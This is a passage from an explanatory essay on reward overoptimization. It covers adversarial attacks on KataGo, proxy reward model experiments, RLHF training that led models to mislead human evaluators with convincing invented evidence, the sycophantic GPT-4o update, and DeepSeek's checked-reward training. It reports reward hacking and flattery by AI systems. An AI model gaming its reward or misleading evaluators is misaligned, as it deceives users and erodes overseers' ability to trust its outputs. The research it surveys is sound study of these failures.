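The gift attack exploits a different mistake. KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it then needs to capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network received an input marking the moves the rule forbids.

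The defenses made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, KataGo usually beat every earlier adversary, and the separately trained adversary almost never won once KataGo used 4,096 visits. But finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them, which limited how many kinds of attack KataGo could be trained on. To a person, the different rings look much alike and are about equally easy to defend against, but training KataGo on one kind did not reliably help it against another.

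Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, since two different kinds of network had the same weakness, but they say deep learning in general might have it. A program that always plays a copy of itself may never have to defend such a ring. A lack of these positions in training can't be the whole explanation, because KataGo still failed after training on many examples of the attack. Human games might not have helped much either, as these rings are very uncommon in normal play. Training the same network on human games and attacking it in the same way would directly test whether self-play is the cause.

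### Choosing where self-play starts

Training on selected positions worked better for openings. A corner sequence called Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger has extremely complicated variations, some of which require an unusual move to avoid falling behind. Wang and colleagues report that Wu solved KataGo's problems with the sequence by adding a large collection of these variations to its training, and that other programs still play some of them badly.

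KataGo's release notes, *Experimental Neural Nets*, describe networks trained partly for this purpose. Between 5% and 10% of the data that set up their self-play came from human games and other outside sources. Some positions served only as starting points. Others included a hint, a surprising and possibly good move that the search had to examine more deeply. KataGo still played all the games itself, so people influenced which moves it considered but did not decide whether those moves were good.

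A more extreme example is KataGo's training run on Igo Hatsuyoron 120, a classic Go problem. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* explains that about 70% of the self-play games started from the problem, and the rest were ordinary games to keep KataGo good at normal play. Most of the 70% began partway through earlier human solutions or lines that the program had preferred. The developers did not know whether KataGo could learn the problem at all, because Go programs were known to struggle with large fights and unusual shapes.

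An opening is easier to repair this way because its variations follow known sequences that a developer can collect. The rings can take many shapes and appear almost anywhere on the board, and an adversary can look for the ones the developer left out.

### Why self-play misses these errors

A network trained on self-play is most reliable in the kinds of positions its own games reach, because training reduces the average squared error over those positions. Suppose one position in a million contains a ring, and the network predicts a certain win (+1) when the result is a loss (−1). The squared error is 4, but it adds only 0.000004 to the average, so training does little to correct it. Ordinary matches would rarely reveal the mistake, as with Stockfish's fortresses, but an opponent who knows how to build the ring can use it to win nearly every game.

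A position that self-play reaches often can still get the wrong value if the program plays it badly, as with the opening slot in backgammon. Wang and colleagues built a position that Black can always win by connecting two black groups whenever White threatens to separate them. Playing against itself, KataGo loses this position as Black 40% of the time. A network trained on those games would learn to give Black about a 60% chance of winning, which correctly predicts KataGo's results but badly underrates the position.

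Errors from human judgment tend to show up in more ordinary positions, such as the backgammon openings where experts slotted. More examples from the same experts would repeat these errors, and KataGo would rarely encounter a ring in more games against itself. But human judgment and self-play can sometimes reveal each other's mistakes. Self-play corrected the experts' openings, and a person who has played Go for a few months might see how to save KataGo's ring.

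In RLHF, the language model is more like the adversary than like KataGo. Developers usually train it against a fixed reward model, so a mistake that is rare in the comparison data can become common if it gets a high score. But the adversary had to win games to benefit from KataGo's mistakes, while a language model can get a high reward for a bad answer.

Wang and colleagues could expose KataGo's weakness without anyone having to judge a position, because the rules of Go determine who wins and they could train their adversary on wins and losses alone. Wu used positions from the adversary's games in the next round of training. Yet professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for about three years without exploiting the weakness, as far as the researchers know. To find it by playing, someone would have had to continue a game that looked lost almost until they captured the ring.

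## Reward models trained on human preferences, and what happens when they are optimized

Unlike a game of Go, a chatbot's answer has no final result to check a reward model against, so many experiments on overoptimization create an artificial one. Some hide a known score from the system during training. Others use one reward model in place of human judges and train another to imitate its judgments.

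### Learning a hidden score from comparisons

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained a system on robotics tasks and Atari games whose true scores they knew. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and compared pairs of clips, usually taking three to five seconds per comparison. The system learned from these choices alone, and the researchers used the true scores only to measure its performance.

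On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match a system trained on the true score. In another test, a program answered 1,400 comparisons using the true score, and training on the resulting learned reward worked slightly better than training on the score itself. The researchers suggest that the learned reward was also higher for behavior that usually leads to a high score later, which makes learning easier. Human comparisons worked especially well for a four-legged robot called Ant, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright.

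Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were mixed. In the driving game Enduro, a program learning from the real score rarely passed another car by chance, so it had little to learn from. People rewarded any progress towards passing, and the system trained on their choices did better. In Qbert, the system never got past the first level with human comparisons, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. In Space Invaders and Breakout, training on learned rewards improved play, but not as much as training on the real score, even when a program answered the comparisons without error.

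Those failures limited the system, but the reward became misleading when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. The early comparisons had covered only the early policy's behavior, and the reward model captured only part of the true score.

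### One reward model as the judge of another

Measuring overoptimization in language models with real people would take a huge number of comparisons, because researchers would need fresh judgments at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it using 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimized a language model against one of the proxies and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

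They optimized in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by best-of-n sampling, in which the proxy picks the highest-scoring of n answers. Here is what one small proxy picked when the question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?":

| Answers generated | Answer picked | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
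| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy picked the right answer from ten candidates, but from a hundred it picked a wrong one that it scored much higher. The gold model also makes mistakes, since it rated the pothole above the sponge. Results for single questions are erratic like this, but averages over many questions follow a smooth curve.

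### The two curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the distance between the optimized model and the starting model. The log-ratio in the RLHF drift penalty, averaged over the trained model's answers, is called the KL divergence, and the distance d is its square root. For best-of-n sampling,

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

so choosing among 16 answers gives a KL of about 1.8 and a distance of about 1.35.

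If R is the gain in gold score over the starting model, the fitted curves are

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how fast further optimization eats into the gain. (This β is unrelated to the strength of the drift penalty, which often has the same letter.) Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.1 in the best-of-n formula:

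| Distance d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 12 | −2.4 |

The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), which is 5 here. At d = 10 the answers are no better than the starting model's, and beyond that they are worse. These numbers only illustrate the shape of the curve, because reaching d = 5 would mean choosing among about 200 billion answers. If β were 0.2, the peak would come at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers, and the best gain would be half as large.

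Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 answers per question. They then tested it with up to 60,000 answers, which corresponds to a distance of about 3.2, and it predicted the new results well.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7, then falls to zero by 7.4. Distances are not comparable between the two methods because reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model for the same improvement. When the researchers compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the results were similar, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

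### Why the true score falls

Random errors in a reward model can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. When an answer stands out by some amount on the proxy, its expected advantage in true quality is

true advantage = proxy advantage × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

where Var is the variance. If quality and noise vary equally, half of every point gained on the proxy is real. Selecting harder still improves the answers, only more slowly than the proxy score suggests.

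The true score falls only if the errors get worse as the answers become more unusual. For example, Gao and colleagues note that if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping. They attribute β mainly to errors of this kind. Shannon's piece values fail for a similar reason when a search reaches positions unlike the ones chess players had in mind.

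This curve also appears in some later methods that train the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted the results of these methods, with GPT-4 as the true judge. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports the same rise and fall across alignment methods and model sizes.

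### How model size and data move the peak

In the 2022 experiments, larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started better, but both peaked at almost the same distance.

Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not change the gold score, while training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. Gao and colleagues did not find a simple rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data.

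Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

When K is smaller than log M, the limit on drift holds the model back, so allowing more drift helps. When K is larger, the model is held back by too few comparisons. A developer with more comparisons can therefore allow more drift, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

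To test this, Aouad and colleagues treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true scores and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They recorded the best true score that each proxy could reach. The formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in these scores. It implies steeply diminishing returns, because going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted about equally well, so the exact form is uncertain. The larger training sets also contained more prompts, so part of the improvement may come from greater variety.

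Their theory assumes a proxy that makes the best possible estimate from its comparisons. Optimizing such a proxy harder never lowers the expected true reward, which levels off because the data is limited. Optimizing a real reward model can lower the true reward, because real models also extrapolate badly to answers unlike those they trained on.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, extended the question to reward models that are language models and state which of two answers is better. The task was creative writing, and a 32-billion-parameter model trained on votes for Reddit stories stood in for human judgment. Increasing the judge's size helped even beyond the size of the model it was training. A 4-billion-parameter writer's score peaked at 1,488 Elo with a judge of its own size and at 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter judge.

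This study also complicates the earlier finding about the size of the trained model. When judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, a 4-billion-parameter writer peaked around training step 320, but an 8-billion-parameter writer peaked around step 130. A more capable model may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, though the researchers did not establish the cause.

### When a more accurate reward model is a worse teacher

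Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly can train a language model arbitrarily slowly.

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. Suppose a language model gives two equally likely answers. One reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank the answers correctly, but the variance of the scores is 0.16 in the first case and 0.0001 in the second. Small gaps give the training algorithm almost no reason to prefer one answer. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

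(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

with other factors held fixed. In this example, the minimum time is about 12 times as long with the narrowly spaced scores.

The researchers tested the idea on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, treating another reward model's scores as the true reward. They trained some reward models on the language model's own answers and others on a public dataset of answers. They also made an artificial reward that kept the true ranking but moved the scores closer together. All scores below use the same scale.

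| Reward used in training | Accuracy on the model's own answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from the model's own answers | 66% | 0.63 |
| Learned from the public dataset | 59% | 0.31 |
| True ranking, scores squeezed together | 100% | 0.11 |
| True reward | 100% | 0.26 |

The squeezed reward improved the language model much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. During the first couple of passes through the data, a learned reward beat the true reward it imitated. Reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement after one pass, while accuracy on the model's own answers had a correlation of −0.28. The negative sign means little, because the comparison covered only a handful of rewards and one of them was built to be accurate but to improve the model slowly. A measure that combined accuracy with variance had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

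Accuracy matters more as training goes on. With a learned reward, the true score leveled off sooner and could fall if training continued long enough. In another test, the least accurate of four public reward models had the highest variance for every language model. Training on it produced the largest rise in its own score, but not in the true score. The best reward model also differed between language models, so no single ranking could have identified it.

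Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so narrow gaps between them don't matter, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for this method. Tesauro's backgammon networks likewise chose good moves even though they estimated the winning chances poorly. Go programmers did find a related reversal, in which stronger policies made worse playouts.

In 2026, Raychev and colleagues found another reversal when they compared judges that reasoned before giving a verdict with judges that gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold judge at all five sizes. But in seven of eight matched settings, the verdict-only judges trained writers that reached a higher peak, and their average lead over all eight settings was 126 Elo. Training a judge for longer could also lead to a worse writer. A reasoning judge that was 79.2% accurate produced a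 better writer than a later version of itself that was 82.3% accurate.

The verdict-only judges may not have produced better stories. The two kinds of judge were trained by different methods, and the gold judge was itself verdict-only, so it may have shared the verdict-only judges' preferences. When a different language model compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the one from the verdict-only side in 42, about what chance would give. In one setting, 94% of the stories produced at the verdict-only peak began with the same line, which would bother someone reading a hundred of them, though perhaps not someone choosing a single story. The result still shows that agreement with a judge on existing stories did not predict how that judge rated the stories produced by training.

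### How well benchmarks predict the result

A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark can be a poor guide to how well it trains a language model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) gives results for eight strong reward models that scored between 55.5 and 68.5 on its benchmark. The language models trained with them by reinforcement learning all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best language model, although differences this small may be due to chance.

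*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) measured how closely the ranking of reward models on a benchmark matched the ranking of the language models they trained. A score of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The paper's own benchmark scored 0.37 for reinforcement learning and 0.26 for best-of-n sampling. Two earlier benchmarks scored 0.03 and 0.14 for reinforcement learning.

A test that also checks the judge's reasoning may work better. *R-Align* (2026) found that verdict accuracy was only weakly related to results after training, while a score that also considered the reasoning correlated with those results at 0.947 on one dataset. This fits what Raychev and colleagues suggest, that a judge rewarded only for correct verdicts may learn reasoning that works on its training examples but fails on new kinds of answer.

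Benchmarks are probably still useful for rejecting poor reward models. The least accurate of the four models in Razin and colleagues' test also had the lowest benchmark score. Benchmarks seem much less useful for choosing among good models, which is the choice a developer usually faces.

### More convincing without being more correct

All of these experiments used one model in place of human judgment. Gao and colleagues point out that this leaves out another source of error, the gap between what people choose and what they want. A language model could score highly on a reward model that perfectly imitates its raters and still give wrong answers, if the raters don't notice the errors.

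Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with real people. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters, small for the time, to answer questions about long passages and to solve programming problems. For the questions, they used a reward model trained either on people's evaluations of similar answers or on people's general preferences among chatbot responses. For programming, they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

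The researchers gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer and ten students ten minutes to judge each program. None of the judges knew whether an output came from before or after reinforcement learning.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
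| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved of the trained models' outputs more often, but correctness barely changed. Before training, the question-answering model's invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. Afterwards, the model produced convincing statistics and more consistent arguments. The programs became harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators put in no less effort, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

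A later reanalysis in ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the setup. The reward models never saw the passages the questions were about, so they could not tell whether an answer was correct. The training code also cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, though it can learn to sound convincing.

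The reanalysis repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but gave full passages to both a newer language model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When the researchers cut the passages short again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the programming model, where about a third of the problem descriptions had also been cut short. Wen and colleagues told them that the missing information was intentional, because human raters often can't check everything either.

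People did accept more wrong answers, whatever the cause. The experiment is better evidence about what happens when the source of the reward can't check the answer, and it doesn't show that ordinary preference training has the same effect. The corrected version used the same general kind of reward model, but the language model learned to be right more often because the reward model could compare each answer with the passage.

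### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A larger failure affected ChatGPT users. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which then ran the chatbot. The update flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company combines several rewards in reinforcement learning. The GPT-4o update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often points to a real problem, but users can also favor answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the influence of the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. In an earlier statement, reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025),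 OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Before release, the update's scores on standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response and release the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

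Asking users whether they liked the new model could not reveal a flaw that came from rewarding what users liked, just as a test based on Tesauro's own moves could not reveal his mistakes in backgammon. OpenAI's account shows that users' immediate approval can rise while the company and many users think the product has got worse. The account does not describe a controlled experiment, so it can't show how much of the change came from the thumbs ratings.

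### What preference training achieved, and which remedies work

Preference training would not have spread if it usually failed in these ways. Christiano and colleagues used it to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody knew how to write a scoring rule, with 900 comparisons collected in less than an hour. In OpenAI's InstructGPT work, raters preferred the answers of a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, a writer peaked at 961 Elo with a verdict-only judge trained on preferences, compared with 476 when the same judge had no such training. On Gao's curve, quality rises before it falls, so developers who stop optimizing in time keep the gain.

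Collecting fresh comparisons during training addresses the cause of the decline most directly, because people get to judge the unusual answers that optimization has produced. Christiano and colleagues found that it prevented the endless volleys in Pong. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the effect for language models. If developers split a distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model before each one, the final score should rise by

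β × d × log k

In the earlier example with α = 1 and β = 0.5, one stage of reinforcement learning up to its peak gains 1.36. Two stages covering the same distance would gain 2.30, and four would gain 3.24. Each doubling of the number of stages adds the same amount, so each extra stage adds less than the one before. These gains are calculated, not measured, on the assumption that α and β stay the same from stage to stage. Fresh feedback, whether comparisons or the thumbs ratings used in the GPT-4o update, also can't correct errors that the raters don't notice.

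Another remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores. Suppose three models score one answer 2.0, 1.9 and 2.1, and another 4.0, 0.5 and 3.9. The second answer has the higher average, but a cautious rule that compares the lowest scores would choose the first. Christiano and colleagues averaged about three models in their 2017 system. Aouad and colleagues cite later work in which ensembles and deliberately pessimistic scores reduced overoptimization, including a 2023 paper whose title says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Models trained on the same people's choices tend to share mistakes, and they don't disagree when they all make the same one. Razin and colleagues add that an ensemble may speed up training, since several models are less likely than one to give a set of answers nearly equal scores.

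The evidence for drift penalties is weaker than their popularity suggests. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty made training settle closer to the starting model, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without the penalty, so the effect was the same as stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Raychev and colleagues tested five strengths of a setting that resists drift, from 0.1 down to 0.002. The weakest gave the best result, peaking at 1,122 Elo compared with 357 for the strongest, which mostly prevented useful learning over that stretch of training. Both results can hold because, under Aouad and colleagues' formula, the right amount of drift depends on how much the reward model has learned.

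To stop training when the true score peaks, a developer has to know when that happens. In the experiments, a gold model showed when the true score began to fall. In practice, developers need careful human judgments that were not used in training, or tasks where a mechanical check can replace the reward model.

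## Language models rewarded for checked answers

For some tasks, a computer can check the answer without a judge. It can compare an answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, run a program against a set of tests, or verify every step of a formal proof. In language model training, a reward based on such a check is the closest counterpart to the result of a game. The two differ because the rules of chess define winning completely, while a check covers only what its designers thought to test.

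### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero and R1, models that write out long reasoning before they answer. The accompanying paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), later appeared in *Nature*. R1-Zero began as a base model, trained only to predict text. DeepSeek skipped the usual step of training it on worked examples, because human patterns of reasoning might limit what it explored.

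Fixed rules determined the reward, which had two equally weighted parts, accuracy and format. An answer earned the accuracy part if its final result matched the known solution or its program passed the tests, and the format part if its reasoning was inside the required tags. The quality of the reasoning did not affect the reward.

The training algorithm, GRPO, compares a model's answers with one another:

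1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question, and the rules score them.
2. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation.
3. Training makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. A cap limits the size of each change, and a small penalty discourages drift from a recent version of the model.

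Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and only the accuracy reward counts. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every answer gets zero and the question provides no training signal.

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers also grew longer, and the number of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" rose five- to sevenfold.

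Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights, R1-Zero started from a base model already trained on a large amount of mathematics and code. The training data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's early attempts with two much smaller base models brought no meaningful gains on AIME.

### Why DeepSeek left reward models until last

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models in reasoning training because it had seen language models exploit them during long training runs, a problem called reward hacking. Retraining the reward models to counter this would also have required more computing and complicated the process.

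R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and added stages of imitation and a final stage that included reward models for helpfulness and safety. In the table, AIME and Codeforces programming contests have checkable answers, while AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge which of two answers is better.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval |
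|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 1444 | 24.7% |
| Base model after a few thousand readable examples | 59.0% | 1534 | 50.1% |
| After training on checked rewards | 74.0% | 1687 | 55.8% |
| After imitating 800,000 selected examples | 78.1% | 1746 | 62.1% |
| R1, after checked rewards and reward models | 79.8% | 2029 | 87.6% |

The model that imitated readable examples scored almost 19 points lower on AIME than R1-Zero, and training with rewards for checked answers recovered most of the difference. The last training stage added less than two points on AIME but more than 25 on AlpacaEval.

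DeepSeek used the preference rewards for only the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps. When it used the helpfulness model for longer, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell, as in the overoptimization experiments. Another DeepSeek model, not people, made the comparisons used to train this reward model, so the failure shows a weakness of learned rewards rather than of human judgment in particular.

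### The attempt at AlphaGo-style search

DeepSeek also tried to copy AlphaGo's method. It had a language model break its answers into steps, used a value model to guide a tree search through those steps, and trained both models on the answers the search found.

Searching over possible continuations while answering helped when a ready-made value model guided the search, but repeated rounds of search and training did not keep improving the language model. One reason was that there are far more possible continuations than in chess. DeepSeek limited how many the search could try from each point, and the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The other reason was that DeepSeek could not train the value model to judge unfinished reasoning well enough. AlphaGo's success had depended on the steady improvement of its value network.

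DeepSeek does not rule out tree search. *DeepSearch* (2025) put it back into training with checked rewards. It treated every 256 tokens (short pieces of text) as one move and searched up to about 64 moves deep. Longer moves made the tree narrower and correct solutions harder to find.

### Proof checkers

Formal proofs come closest to a game with fixed rules. In a proof system such as Lean, a mathematician or a model writes a proof in a precise language, and a program accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. A model can therefore attempt any number of proofs and have each one reliably checked, much as a Go program can play any number of games.

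The checker verifies the proof, but not whether the formal statement means what people intended. If someone mistranslates a theorem so that its assumptions contradict each other, a valid proof is easy to find, because anything follows from a contradiction.

The same problem arises when people try to prove a program correct, because they first need a precise statement of what it should do. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model to write such statements as conditions on a program's output that a computer can test. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 96.3% of about 300 test problems within 256 attempts each, up from 85.7%.

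### Does the training add ability?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether rewarding checked answers teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. The paper measures pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 1% of the time. Training raises the first success rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 10.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves the first and has a 92% chance of solving the second, while the trained model can solve only the first.

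Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Here are their results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2,000 mathematics problems:

| Training steps | Training problems, one attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, one attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
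| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, single-attempt accuracy rose by another 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones. In a separate test on the 30 AIME 2024 problems, the base model solved 23 given enough attempts. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score, so the researchers read its solutions to the hardest problems. Of the six AIME problems they could classify, five had at least one correct chain of reasoning. Three of the six training algorithms they compared slightly raised the 256-attempt score on new problems, so training did not always lower the score with many attempts.

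Yue and colleagues contrast this with AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and kept improving. A language model has too many possible outputs to start from random ones, so it relies on its earlier training to produce sensible answers. That training also limits what it tries, because answers far from its usual ones are mostly nonsense and earn no reward.

GRPO's group size probably contributes to the lost problems. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites later work that traced them to rare successes that never appear in a small group. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight answers contains no success 92% of the time, and a group of 32 contains none 72% of the time. When Yue and colleagues increased the group size from 8 to 32, the trained model solved slightly more problems given many attempts, but the base model still overtook it.

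*AuXSpec* is a strong counterexample. With 256 attempts, 33 problems were solvable only after reinforcement learning and one only before it. However, the trained model's lead had narrowed from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, partly because it had few problems left to solve. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites another reply, ProRL, which argues that prolonged training lets a model solve some problems that the base model misses even with extensive sampling.

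Other recent results are closer to Yue and colleagues' view. *What Outcome RL Buys* concludes that the training mainly helps models finish their answers and solve problems reliably, and rarely lets them solve new ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that single-attempt accuracy rose by 2.1 points while the 64-attempt score fell from 0.667 to 0.633. This drop is weak evidence of a loss, since it would amount to one problem on a 30-problem test.

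The two sides may be describing different parts of the same process. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) found that reinforcement learning changed when a model used its low-level skills but left the skills themselves largely unchanged. A new combination of old skills can solve a problem that the base model would almost never solve, even if it could already do every step. The evidence so far suggests that rewarding checked answers mostly improves reliability, and sometimes adds new solutions when training is long or the starting model is weak at the task.

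### Why random rewards helped some models

If training mostly brings out abilities the model already has, the reward may not need to be very informative. Shao and colleagues tested an extreme case in 2025 by giving rewards at random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. The effect largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems, and models from the Llama and OLMo families improved little or got worse.

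One possible explanation is the cap on how much each update can change a word's probability. If the cap is 20% and the model already chooses a word 90% of the time, the upper limit is 108%, which the probability can never reach, while the lower limit stops any decrease at 72%. Random updates therefore tend to strengthen existing habits. One useful habit of this model was reasoning in the style of computer code.

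The model may also have memorized the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while a Llama model could do so for only 3.8%. On a benchmark the model had not memorized, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that random rewards push the model towards retrieving stored answers. A third group of researchers calculated that the cap's effect is too small to explain the gains. They also found improvements in some models outside the Qwen family, which they attribute to the strength of the starting model.

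The prompt matters too. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that Shao and colleagues left out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box. Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to such details, so the omission may have lowered their starting score and left room for easy gains.

*Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, caps and models. A higher benchmark score after training doesn't show that the model learned from the reward. A control run with random rewards would help show whether it did. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses such runs to study what a model has already learned. Early versions of its model barely improved with any reward. Later ones improved with correct rewards, and some runs that started from versions midway through the base model's training also reached high accuracy with random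 rewards.

### Models that reward themselves

Many problems have no known answer to check against, so researchers have tried letting the model supply its own reward. Some methods have the model grade its own answers, and others reward confidence or agreement with the majority of its answers. *SeRL* (2025) has a model write new questions and answer each one several times, then rewards the answers that match the most common one.

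Rewarding a model for matching the majority of its own answers can teach it to give in one attempt the answer it would have reached by voting. For R1-Zero on AIME, that would raise accuracy from 77.9% to about 86.7%. But if a model gives one wrong answer to a question 45% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time, training rewards the wrong answer, which makes it more common and more likely to win the next vote. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under this reward the probability of the most likely answer approaches 100%, whether or not it is correct. There was a similar danger in Samuel's checkers program, whose evaluation could be fully consistent with itself and still be useless.

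*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows how quickly this can go wrong. When a small general-purpose model trained on science questions with majority voting, its reward jumped, then its performance fell. Training collapsed completely when the reward was confidence instead. Among the tested combinations of model and subject, only a mathematics model trained on mathematics stayed stable with majority voting. Even that model collapsed after about 200 steps when it was rewarded for confidence.

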